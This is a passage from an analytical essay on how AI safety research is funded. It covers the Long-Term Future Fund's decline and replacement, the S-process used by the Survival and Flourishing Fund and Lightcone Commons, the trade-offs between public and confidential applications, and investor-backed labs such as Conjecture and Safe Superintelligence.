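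Alexander Turner's grants grew as he built a research record. He received $30,000 in 2020 to study when AI systems would seek power over their surroundings, another $30,000 in 2021, and $31,500 in 2022. In 2023 the fund gave $115,411 to a team of five that he led, and then approved $220,000 for another year of his own research.

Habryka had never been very enthusiastic about Turner's research directions, but he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner kept finding more than Habryka expected. He wrote that work that proved him partly wrong about a direction deserved more encouragement than work whose effects he could predict.

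Steering vectors, one of Turner's results, change what a language model writes by adding numbers to its internal activity as it runs. Habryka wanted the field to try many more simple ideas of this kind. He was less happy with the formal presentation of the earlier theorems about power, which had led readers to overestimate what the theorems proved.

Joseph Bloom had a shorter record when he received $50,000 in February 2023 for six months of research. He was studying how a small model trained on a simple task made its decisions, and he had written up a first result. A referee ranked him among the top three participants on a training course. The manager thought he would probably be more productive in an organisation and encouraged him to apply for jobs, but considered the grant a good use of money if nobody hired him. Within months he had received more funding, and Anthropic had mentioned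 his work in a research update.

The managers chose which grants to describe at length, and most recipients got only a line in a table, so these three cases probably make the fund look more successful than it was. In 2023 a reader asked how many recipients of training grants were doing useful work several years later, and the fund had no figures to publish. A manager said that informal internal checks were encouraging and that the fund was planning an evaluation with outsiders.

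### The shortage after FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, which had been one of the largest funders of AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants soon afterwards. If it had applied the new standard earlier in 2022, it would have rejected 28% of the projects it had funded.

Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund kept rising, from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in the first half of 2023. By 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,871 in reserve, enough for about a month at its recent spending rate. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the applications it would otherwise have funded.

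The reports *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) show the results.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out | $12.16m | $5.36m |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Grants per month | 20 | 13 |
| Average grant | about $37,000 | about $38,000 |
| Share of all applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
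| Share accepted after the first screening | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The average grant hardly changed, so the fund saved money by supporting fewer people. Habryka had considered paying researchers substantially less so that the field could cope better with sudden losses, but he was very unsure whether lower pay was worth losing the people who would leave.

Waiting times were also a problem. The median wait was 29 days in the first period. In September 2023 Zhang put the median at about a month and the average at about two months, so some people waited far longer than most. The shortage made the waits worse because managers were holding applications while hoping for new donations, trying to pass some to other funders, and spending time on fundraising that they could have spent on replies. One person who had applied at the end of April wrote more than four months later that two emails had gone unanswered,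 and a manager apologised.

A researcher on a six-month grant who expected to wait two months for a decision had to reapply four months in. If the fund then put the application on hold, the researcher had to choose between living on savings and looking for a job. People who had accepted 70% of industry pay could save less. Those with no other income were more likely to give up, however good their research was.

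Open Philanthropy could not take over these grants because it had only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants and no open applications for that work. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund and also worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated that only about 10% of the fund's better applicants had also applied there. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. It now offered to add $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million, as the fund tried to become more independent of it.

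### The Transformative AI Fund

The fund never regained its earlier size. In late 2024 one of its managers argued that it needed well over $1 million a year to be useful, since that amount would fund only about ten people for a year. In 2025 it gave barely more than $1 million.

The Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7 million left, three times what it gave in 2025, so lack of money doesn't seem to be why it closed. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, the outgoing head wrote that he and the other managers had better uses for their time. He also mentioned legal difficulties. Grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to politics created extra work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds, so he had begun to limit what he would consider.

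The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, also backs early-stage projects and accepts applications all year, but it considers other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, only where AI is involved. Its grants are typically below $150,000. It received about $0.9 million of the old fund's balance as a seed grant. The old fund's managers are distributing the other $2.8 million to existing applicants and through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka started.

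The new fund has a different name because the outgoing head thought the old one's reputation reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which assesses funds for donors, took a similar view and said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that its evaluation of the old fund did not apply to the new one. It plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once there is a record to examine.

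The two funds also take different approaches to staffing. The outgoing head doubted that full-time grantmakers could develop deep views of a field, since they spend little time doing the work themselves. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and is hiring a full-time colleague who will work mainly on grantmaking. Quick and reliable replies are among its top priorities. This is probably better for applicants whose rent depends on a decision, but those with an unfinished theory may be worse off unless the new staff regularly ask specialists to read such work.

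### Public proposals: Manifund and grantmaking.ai

In February 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $200,000 to three engineers who were building Manifold, a website for betting play money on future events. One of them, Austin Chen, later co-founded Manifund, where researchers can raise money by posting proposals that anyone can read and comment on. Any donor can contribute, and so can regrantors, who have budgets from larger donors and don't need a committee's approval.

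Regranting can help unusual projects. Suppose five people score a proposal on the animal welfare fund's scale, and one gives it a 5 while the others give it a 1. The average is 1.8, so a fund with a threshold of 2.5 would reject it, but the person who gave it a 5 could fund it as a regrantor. Such grants sometimes succeed, as with the research group Timaeus.

The same freedom is dangerous if the other four have good reason to think the project would do harm. Suppose they each give it −2. The average is then −0.6, so a committee would refuse, but one regrantor could still pay for it. Public comments give the other four a chance to object first.

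The newer site grantmaking.ai combines a public database of AI safety projects with community reviews. In July 2026 it invited applications for grants of $5,000 to $50,000 from a $1 million pool, as announced in *Open Thread 441* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. It made 33 grants, to 6% of applicants. If it spent the full $1 million, the average grant was about $30,000, slightly less than the Long-Term Future Fund used to give.

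Despite the low acceptance rate, the other applicants may still have gained something, because their proposals can stay in the database, where another donor may find them. A rejected application to a private fund usually helps nobody else unless the applicant has allowed the fund to share it.

### Who needs a private application

A Long-Term Future Fund manager objected in 2024 that nobody with money was obliged to evaluate a project posted on Manifund. The manager also objected that applicants could not share private circumstances or background information with a funder, because everything there was public.

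The second objection is especially strong for research that may be dangerous to publish. In July 2022 the fund gave $9,000 for a short workshop to criticise a new alignment research programme and assess its hazards. To raise that money on a public site, the applicant might have had to describe the programme before knowing whether that was safe.

Applicants also have ordinary reasons to want privacy. They may not want their current employer to know that they hope to leave, or may need to explain an illness. Referees are likely to be more honest about an applicant's weaknesses if neither the applicant nor the public will read their comments.

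A manager of the fund wrote in 2023 that grants involving dangerous ideas were "very much in the minority" among requests for anonymity. Most people who asked for privacy did not want to be publicly associated with effective altruism, although nearly all grantees had ties to that community. The manager still thought it very important that at least one funder accept dangerous research without requiring a public report, but did not want to use this to justify all the other anonymous grants.

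Zhang and colleagues report that from May 2023 to March 2024, 25 grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund, who received $790,251 in total, asked it to hide their names in its public report. Another 13, who received $529,819, asked it to publish nothing about their grants. Together they received about a quarter of the money, so donors had to trust the managers' judgement on those grants.

Openness lets donors check that judgement. One reader of the fund's 2023 report, whose organisation treated patients in rural Uganda, wrote that the report's plain explanations made AI safety funding seem less like a black box. Another questioned whether a workshop on AI consciousness had much to do with preventing extinction, and a grantmaker from Open Philanthropy defended it in detail. This exchange was possible only because the fund had disclosed the grant. Public proposals allow more scrutiny, because readers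 can object before the money is spent and can see what funders turned down.

A manager suggested letting donors earmark their gifts for public grants. A reader replied that this would change little, because the fund could pay for anonymous grants with everyone else's money. If anonymous grants made up 10% of spending, the fund could keep making them at the same level until more than 90% of its donations were earmarked. The manager answered that the remaining donors would notice much sooner. If 80% of donations were earmarked, half of the unearmarked money would go to anonymous grants, and few people would want to give on those terms.

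The manager also proposed sending confidential write-ups to larger donors if the grantee agreed. This would let more people check a grant without making it public, although small donors would still see nothing. Another reader wanted the rules to depend on the size of the grant, with strong privacy for junior researchers receiving small sums and more disclosure from anyone receiving around $200,000 a year. Most of the fund's anonymous grants were for $30,000 or less, so this rule would not affect most of those recipients. It would mainly affect the larger grants, which accounted for much more of the money.

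## Confidential applications judged by a panel: the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

A researcher who can't safely describe a plan on a public website may still be willing to show it to a small panel. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, evaluators called recommenders read applications that the public never sees. In July 2026 Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which uses much the same method and is open to any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year.

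The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both use the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar to an applicant would do, and software calculates grants from those estimates. Before committing any money, a funder can see how the grants would change if they trusted one evaluator more and another less.

### How the S-process works

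An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund first goes to "speculators", people chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers to approve early grants. An early grant guarantees the applicant a place in the full round, and most successful applicants receive the money within a month of approval. A recommender can add an application that no speculator has backed, but the fund describes this as rare. Over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds already had an early grant.

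The recommenders then write notes on the applicants and draw a marginal value curve for each one they evaluate. The curve shows how much good the recommender expects from the next dollar, given what the applicant already has. It usually slopes down. For example, the first $50,000 might keep a mathematician at work for half a year, while the next $50,000 might pay for a useful but not essential assistant. Recommenders discuss their curves with each other and revise them.

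Tallinn also draws curves, but for recommenders rather than applicants. For example, he might want one recommender to direct $1 million and another to direct the next million.

The software hands out the money in small slices. In the version that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) used in late 2023, recommenders took turns, and each slice went wherever it had the highest value on that recommender's curves. In the 2025 round, Tallinn could also make final adjustments before the fund published its recommendations. A round takes six to eight months.

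In the S-process, each recommender directs a share of the money, so one enthusiast on the panel can be enough to fund research that few people understand. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, averaged its managers' scores.

### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations, well above the $10–20 million the fund had expected. Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks. The Freedom Track looked for work against concentrations of power, and the Fairness Track looked for ways to use AI to help disadvantaged people, but all three tracks could recommend any eligible applicant.

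| Source of recommendation | Recommenders | Expected | Recommended | Per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12m | $14.97m | $2.5m |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4m | $13.99m | $4.7m |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4m | $1.80m | $0.6m |
| Average of all twelve recommenders' curves | none | not stated | $3.58m | not applicable |

The fund expected the two smaller tracks to direct similar amounts, but the Freedom Track directed almost eight times as much as the Fairness Track. Tallinn's curves for the recommenders probably account for much of the gap. An applicant therefore needed a recommender who liked the work and whom Tallinn trusted with a lot of money.

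The fund recommended grants for research led by three individual theorists: $258,000 for John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for James Payor. These grants averaged about six times the size of a typical Long-Term Future Fund grant, but together they made up only 2% of the round. The Fairness Track recommended nothing for any of the three.

Payor had already received $210,000 from speculators, more than the panel went on to recommend. The speculators' decision, made months before the recommenders finished, was the one that mattered for him. Speculators resemble regrantors in this respect, and a researcher whose work none of them understands has little chance of reaching the panel.

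Individuals must also have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts the grant on their behalf, before they apply. Wentworth and Lorell used Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that Habryka runs. Finding a sponsor is a minor obstacle for someone who knows people in the field, but a larger one for someone who doesn't.

The panel's expertise brings conflicts of interest, as it did at Open Philanthropy. Nate Soares of MIRI was a Main Track recommender in the round in which MIRI received its matching grant, although 97% of the amount recommended for MIRI came from the Freedom Track.

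For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, including up to $12 million in separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. That left $14–28 million for the main round, where alignment research competes for money with AI policy and much else.

### Why a funder might hide its interest

Several funders may want the same project funded, and each would prefer that somebody else pay for it. Lightcone Commons' website, *The commons without the tragedy*, explains that charitable funders like to go last because that leaves them more money for things that only they care about.

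This can happen when funders take turns, as in this example with invented numbers. Funders A and B each have $100,000 to give in steps of $50,000, and A goes first. They value each step as follows.

| Project | First step, to A | Second step, to A | First step, to B | Second step, to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Y | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

If both are honest, A funds the first step of X and B funds the first step of Z. A then prefers the first step of Y, worth 6, to the second step of X, worth 4. B prefers the second step of Z to the second step of X. X and Y get one step each and Z gets two. A's total is 10 + 6 = 16 by A's values. B's total is 17 by B's values, because B also benefits from the step of X that A paid for.

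Now suppose A pretends not to care about X. A funds Y and B funds Z, as before. A then funds a second step of Y. X still has nothing, and B values X's first step at 5 but Z's second step at only 4, so B funds X. A's total rises to 10 + 6 + 2 = 18, while B's falls to 13.

Lightcone Commons instead splits the cost of a project among the funders who want to support it, in proportion to their budgets (Habryka 2026). If one funder wants to give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

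Splitting the cost reduces a funder's incentive to hide its interest in a project, but doesn't remove it. In the illustration, A and B would pay $25,000 each for the first step of X. A would then fund the first step of Y and have $25,000 left for half of X's second step. If half a step is worth half as much, A's total is 10 + 6 + 2 = 18, the same as if it had hidden its interest in X. But if A valued the second step of Y at 3 instead of 2, it would get 19 by hiding its interest and still only 18 by being honest.

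Hiding is also risky, so A needs to be fairly confident that B will fund X. Under the turn-taking rule, if B valued the first step of X at only 3, B would give its last $50,000 to Z. X would get nothing, and A's total would be 8 instead of 16.

Lightcone Commons makes it easier to predict what B will do, because by default all funders and evaluators can see each other's order of priorities and notice if one looks odd. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants on both platforms, thinks gaming the system is possible but would be obvious.

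He is probably right about well-known organisations. An evaluator who secretly admires an obscure theorist could more easily justify a low rating by saying that the work was hard to judge. But obscure researchers seldom have two admirers on a panel, so an evaluator who wants the work to continue usually can't leave the funding to someone else.

### Thirty hours for 200 applications

Mowshowitz first served as a recommender in 2021 and struggled to find applications worth funding. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 even more. He wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he had spent far more than the required hours in both years but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable."

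In 2025, one of his rules of thumb was to give low priority to training programmes and to groups that support other groups, because he expected other recommenders to favour them. He still valued mathematical work in the style of Agent Foundations. Theorists were lucky in this, because a recommender with the opposite preference could have set their applications aside just as quickly.

The 2026 round was harder still. Mowshowitz explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours, but over 200 applications remained even after the speculators had filtered them. He could not keep track of so many, even with extensive notes, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

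Thirty hours spread evenly over 200 applications comes to nine minutes each, but recommenders skim all of them and look closely at some. A recommender who spent five minutes skimming each application would use almost 17 of the 30 hours. If twelve recommenders then divided the close reading equally, each would have about 13 hours for 17 applications, or less than 50 minutes per application, before any meetings. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had three to four hours per application in 2022 and still sometimes funded theory they could not follow.

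If each of the twelve recommenders in 2025 had spent 30 hours, they would have directed about $95,000 per hour of work. Mowshowitz pointed out that a recommender might allocate as much money as they would earn in their life, and asked how much time anyone would want to spend on a decision like that. He consistently spent more than the expected 30 hours, sometimes several times as much. An applicant with difficult work depends on finding a recommender willing to spend that extra time.

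Other evaluators have the same problem. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, funded 42 of the 654 applicants to his 2025 grant programme. He told the rest in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that he had turned down some good ideas because he could not evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting them. He announced in *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round.

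Mowshowitz advises donors to support people whose work they know first-hand, especially if others would find that work hard to understand. Part of his reason is adverse selection. Big funders have probably already paid for the best projects that are easy to explain, so the rest are ones that others passed over. A project that others don't know about is a better prospect.

This is good advice for a donor who knows a talented theorist, but most donors don't. It also has the weakness of any friend's endorsement. It is still notable that someone who has served on the panel four times tells donors to look elsewhere for obscure work.

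Mowshowitz also thinks that researchers who must regularly justify themselves start to choose work that others will find easy to judge, and he considers this a serious distortion even when it is not deliberate. A confidential application may let a researcher be more candid about a strange idea, but the idea still has to make sense to someone who has less than an hour to read about it.

Outsiders can learn something from his public guides about what he saw on the panel. He gives his opinion of the organisations he includes, but leaves out, without saying why, those he considers poor choices and any that ask to be removed. An omission might therefore mean that he disliked the work, that the organisation preferred privacy, or that he never had time to look. He had no new edition in December 2026, and Mowshowitz and Chen (2026) begin a fundraising letter with his explanation that he had not found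 the time.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka designed Lightcone Commons partly to save evaluators' time. They can ignore any application outside their expertise, and they don't have to attend meetings. Applicants don't need an early grant to enter a round. They answer four questions about what they are working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved and the practical details. They can edit their answers at any time. The platform can act as fiscal sponsor for individuals.

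A specialist can now spend ten hours on three theoretical applications instead of skimming 200. But Habryka also dropped the requirement to fully evaluate every application. If no evaluator is interested in a researcher's subject, the only person who reads the application may be a screener on the platform's staff, who rates it from one to five stars. One reader of the announcement asked whether these ratings would influence where the money went. They probably will, since busy evaluators are likely to start with the applications with the most stars.

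The evaluators Habryka announced for the first round included himself, Mowshowitz, and Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. This should help theorists, because Soares and Yudkowsky have together spent decades on questions that most grantmakers can't assess. But they also have strong views on which approaches are hopeless, so a researcher they disagree with might do better with a less knowledgeable evaluator.

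Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform takes another 3%, so a $100,000 grant costs the funder $105,000. Funders who give large amounts pay less. Habryka expects a new evaluator to spend at least 40 to 50 hours getting started and another 20 to 30 hours on each quarterly round. If ten evaluators directed equal shares of $20 million, each would earn $40,000 for at least 60 to 80 hours of work.

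This is good pay, and it should attract people who would not do the work unpaid. Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme that used the S-process, paid five evaluators $20,000 each, according to the discussion thread *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?* To earn that much from the new fee, an evaluator has to direct $1 million. Making 33 grants of $30,000 would take far more work than making one large grant, for the same pay. The fee gives evaluators a reason to prefer large organisations, unless funders reward those who find good small projects by trusting them with more money next time.

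Funders can spend much less time than evaluators. Habryka suggests 2 to 3 hours for funders who bring an evaluator they already trust, about 10 hours for those who need to choose one, and 50 hours for those who want to pick projects themselves. Nobody can block another funder's grant. Funders can also give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it at least that much, the first $10,000 of that award replenishes the budget. This makes it cheaper to back an unknown researcher early.

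In July, Habryka expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. His tentative list of funders totaled at least $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn, if others matched it, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz. These two donors accounted for about 60% of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was about to close, was listed for about $2 million.

Applications closed on 23 August, and recommendations were due around 23 October. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided. The round may have been larger than Habryka expected. On 1 November Manifund put the platform's giving for 2026 at $45 million, though this could include money for the second round, which was due to finish in January 2027.

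### What confidentiality can and can't do

A confidential application can include things that nobody would post on Manifund. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can also be franker, because applicants cannot see what evaluators write about them.

Many people can still see an application. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* tells applicants that all the platform's funders, evaluators and direct grantors can read their applications by default. Any of them may show an application to outside referees or reveal publicly that the person applied. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also reserves the right to share applications with other funders it thinks might be interested.

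This matters most for research that might speed up AI capabilities. Mowshowitz hopes that Lightcone Commons will attract people who have become rich from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, some of whom still build AI systems for a living. Habryka wants every funder to treat applications as sensitive, but even a discreet engineer can't forget a useful idea. A researcher who fears helping the AI companies would be unwise to describe such an idea in an application that the companies' staff can read.

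Lightcone Commons lets applicants leave out highly sensitive information and ask evaluators to contact them for it, stating what the evaluators would have to promise in return. This is a sensible way to protect the idea, but busy evaluators then have to contact the applicant before they can understand the application, and many will probably move on to the next one.

Most evaluators could not judge the research even with complete access to it. Even Open Philanthropy's expert reviewers disagreed about MIRI's papers in 2016. An evaluator with an hour to spend on a 60-page proof will learn more from the answer to "Who is involved?" than from the proof. Lightcone Commons does not ask for results in any of its four questions. That is reasonable for a short form, but it means a panel can approve private research without any member having read any of it.

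Donors outside the panel are even less able to tell what its approval means. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes how much each track recommended, but it usually lists a grant's purpose only as "general support". Funders on Lightcone Commons can read most of the evaluations and learn how an evaluator knows an applicant, but someone with $5,000 to give cannot. The fund could help smaller donors, without revealing anything dangerous, by stating next to each grant for private research whether any recommender had read the work.

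## Investors who pay for private research: Conjecture and Safe Superintelligence

Many donors hesitate to pay for research they can't read, but investors have put billions of dollars into it. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, has reportedly raised $8 billion without releasing a product. That is about 14 times what all the funders on Manifund's list gave in 2025. Conjecture, a London start-up, has raised far less, but its work is closer to MIRI's. It does alignment research and keeps it private by default.

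### Conjecture's bargain with its investors

Conjecture announced itself in April 2022. Most of its founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an open research group that had built and publicly released language models. The company raised roughly $10 million that year, mostly from investors. Conjecture (2022) named several of them, including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX.

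Conjecture expected that a company selling products could raise money quickly and remain free to expand its alignment research. It also wanted to appeal to many investors so it could choose those who supported its mission and offer researchers years of security. Its three founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, kept complete control. In the comments on *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the company wrote that it had told investors it never wanted to give up control, even if it went public.

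Conjecture's investors therefore accepted secrecy without any power to overrule the founders. Unlike MIRI's donors, they owned shares, but they had little more control.

### How Conjecture kept secrets

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up AI capabilities. Every project has one of three levels of secrecy:

- Secret: only people on a written list may know about the work.
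- Private: members of certain groups may know, for example the staff of Conjecture and of one other organisation.
- Public: anyone may know.

Conjecture kept any new project secret at first if it might advance capabilities. It did not even want outsiders to learn that it was interested in a published method for training models faster, because its interest might draw attention to the method. It asked staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, and anyone who leaked on purpose would lose their job.

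The policy uses arithmetic to explain why Conjecture doesn't tell its whole staff everything. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is only 21%. For a group of five, it is 77%.

Only Leahy, the chief executive, could see every project. Outsiders had a formal role only when a team wanted to publish private work, which required the agreement of the whole team and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano for this role. They would have judged mainly whether the work was safe to release, rather than how good it was.

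The policy also tells staff to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible. This prevents some leaks, but it leaves evaluators with less to read.

### The 2023 critique

In 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum. They considered most of its public research low-quality and thought that even taken together it fell short of a workshop paper, which has to meet a lower standard than a full conference paper. In its new programme, cognitive emulation, Conjecture aims to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in ways people can follow. The critics could not properly assess the programme because Conjecture was withholding the details as hazardous, and they suggested showing them to a few trusted researchers.

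The critics also questioned Leahy's trustworthiness, partly because of complaints they could not describe without breaking a confidence, so readers could not check this part of the criticism.

Conjecture called the post a hit piece and declined to answer it line by line. It agreed that its research output had been weak and said it had already written this publicly. It also said that in August 2022 it had discussed its plans in confidence with about 15 regrantors and the team at the FTX Future Fund. Conjecture considered this a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had been through, and accused the critics of using material from those discussions. The critics replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions.

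A group that shows donors its private plans risks having them used against it, whoever was right about the leak. Sharing its plans doesn't seem to have brought Conjecture much money either. The critics say Conjecture mostly failed to raise money from the main effective altruism funders, and that the grants it did receive were much smaller than it had asked for.

One commenter thought it unfair to judge Conjecture on its early output, since it was trying many ideas, hoping one would succeed. Another asked how else funders should decide. The critics answered that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to support on speculation alone. They seem right, because while a donor can reasonably pay for six months of one person's untested idea, a company of that size should be able to show somebody why it expects to succeed.

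Conjecture published a plan for "cognitive software" in December 2024. Built In's undated directory entry, *Conjecture*, lists 17 employees and describes work for large businesses. The company had at least 22 employees in 2023. None of this shows whether its private research succeeded.

### Safe Superintelligence and the new laboratories

SSI is even harder to assess. It releases no products or test scores, so the forecasting group FutureSearch decided to rely on press reports and independent experts to determine when SSI has a leading model. FutureSearch's central forecast for that date is April 2031.

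SSI also differs from MIRI in being an AI company. It plans to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, according to Singh (2026) in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Outsiders can't tell how much of its $8 billion pays for alignment research.

"Neolab" is a new name for a company that puts long-term AI research ahead of immediate profit. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs that raised $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35%, or at most ten, had a commercial offering. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. Most neolabs are not primarily safety organisations.

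Other counts are higher. The investment firm Radical Ventures puts the total at $40 billion for more than 40 neolabs over three years. Another investor, Leonis Capital, counts 119 neolabs and $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). The totals depend heavily on how a neolab is defined, but all three counts average between $0.8 billion and $1 billion per laboratory.

### Why investors put up with secrecy

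Investors can benefit from secrecy in a way donors usually can't. If a company discovers a better way to train AI, rivals who can't read the research will find it harder to copy, so the investors' shares are worth more. MIRI compared itself to start-ups that work in secret, but its donors had nothing to gain from keeping a good idea from other researchers.

Investors also rely heavily on the founders' records. Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition system that began the modern boom in neural networks, and later worked on OpenAI's GPT models. David Silver, a leading researcher at Google DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion within months of founding Ineffable Intelligence (Exame, *Como um cientista levantou US$ 1,1 bilhão propondo um novo tipo*, 2026). Its investors included funds linked to the British government.

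Such records are mostly evidence that someone can make AI more capable. Sutskever promised investors very little about his new work. He described it on a podcast as "some ideas that I think are promising and I want to investigate them", according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*.

Shares can also rise long before anyone knows whether the research works. Neuron Makers' *The Talent War* gives SSI's valuation as $5 billion in September 2024 and $32 billion in April 2025. An investor who bought $1 million of shares at the lower valuation would have held up to $6.4 million on paper seven months later, depending on how much new shares had diluted the stake. The investor could then have made money just by finding a more optimistic buyer.

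A neolab's rising valuation is weak evidence that its research is good. Leonis Capital found that when a neolab had no revenue or published results, investors looked at who had founded it, who wanted to join it and how much other investors would pay. Strong demand in one funding round then helped justify a higher price in the next. Biotechnology companies also spend years on research before they earn anything, but they have to pass a series of clinical trials that give investors independent evidence, and neolabs have no equivalent tests.

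Some investors get to see the private work. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) reports that Nvidia decided to invest in SSI after "rare access" to its "closely guarded research". An unnamed person quoted in CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* gave the amount as $5 billion, but the companies disclosed no terms. The deal took only a few weeks to arrange.

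This is close to what Larks wanted from MIRI's large donors, since a major backer had looked at secret work and then endorsed it publicly. But Nvidia is not impartial. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) points out that SSI had mainly used Google's chips, and the deal moves it to Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia may have wanted SSI as a customer even if it found the research merely plausible. Its engineers are also better placed to judge whether a method will use a huge computer well than whether the resulting system will be safe.

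### What a donor could copy

Nvidia's confidential look at the research would be the easiest practice for donors to copy. Conjecture's policy already lets outsiders join the list of people allowed to know about a secret project, so a funder's expert could read the work under a nondisclosure agreement and publish a one-sentence verdict.

The cost of a review matters more for small grants. If an expert spends 20 hours on the work at $200 an hour, the review costs $4,000, which is 13% of a $30,000 grant but 0.4% of a $1 million grant. Several donors could share one reader for small projects, as long as the reader isn't a friend of the researcher or an engineer at a company that could use the idea.

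Investors who ask for continuing access usually get it through information rights, which are contractual promises of regular accounts and reports. A donor can ask for the same promises in a grant agreement. This would have helped MIRI's donors, who never learned what its largest private project cost.

A board seat is harder for donors to copy. A foundation that pays for half of a nonprofit's budget could reasonably ask for one, but a $5,000 donor could not. Directors see budgets, hear about resignations, and can usually help replace a chief executive, but they still can't tell whether a theorem is important unless they understand the mathematics. Conjecture's investors accepted its secrecy even though the founders kept control, so board power can't fully explain why investors tolerate secrecy.

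Donors already copy investors' reliance on track records, which does little for an unknown researcher. Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות* describes first investments of $100–200 million as a way to secure five to ten top researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta can hire them. An independent theorist without competing offers lacks that bargaining power, even if the theory is excellent.

A donation doesn't give the donor shares, but a rich donor can also invest. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, led Anthropic's first large investment round. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports that his investment firm, Metaplanet, has backed Sequent, a London start-up that raised $2.2 million. Sequent's tool searches for mathematical proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Customers may pay for such proofs, but nobody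 is likely to buy a theory of how a superintelligent system should reason about its goals, so Tallinn can fund that kind of theoretical work through donations.

### Profit and safety

Commercial success would repay SSI's investors, but it wouldn't show that SSI's safety research was good. A company can sell a capable system for years before anyone discovers a dangerous flaw in it. Nvidia could profit from selling chips to SSI even if the alignment research failed.

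Good safety research may be worth nothing to shareholders. Suppose SSI proved that its approach could never produce a safe superintelligence. A donor might consider this the most useful result SSI could publish, because it would warn every other laboratory. But it would also mean that the company should stop, after investors had put $8 billion into it.

Investors also have reason to favour the kind of discovery that Conjecture's policy treats as dangerous. A technique that trains models faster is an infohazard under the policy, but it might be the company's most valuable asset. The policy stops employees from leaking the technique, but Conjecture could still use it in a product.

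The critics of 2023 worried about this pressure. They estimated that a third of Conjecture's team was working on products, which then included a transcription service, and feared that competition would push the company to train more powerful models. Conjecture replied that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it. That may be true of companies founded to build it, but it is less reassuring about a small company that set out to do alignment research and needs revenue to continue.

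SSI has promised to release no intermediate products and to stay free of short-term commercial pressure. It can keep that promise while investors are eager to fund it. But Nvidia's investment is meant to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold, and a larger computer costs more to run. If SSI needs more money before it has a safe system to sell, it may have to shrink or release something earlier than it planned.

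## Grants by open call: the UK's Alignment Project

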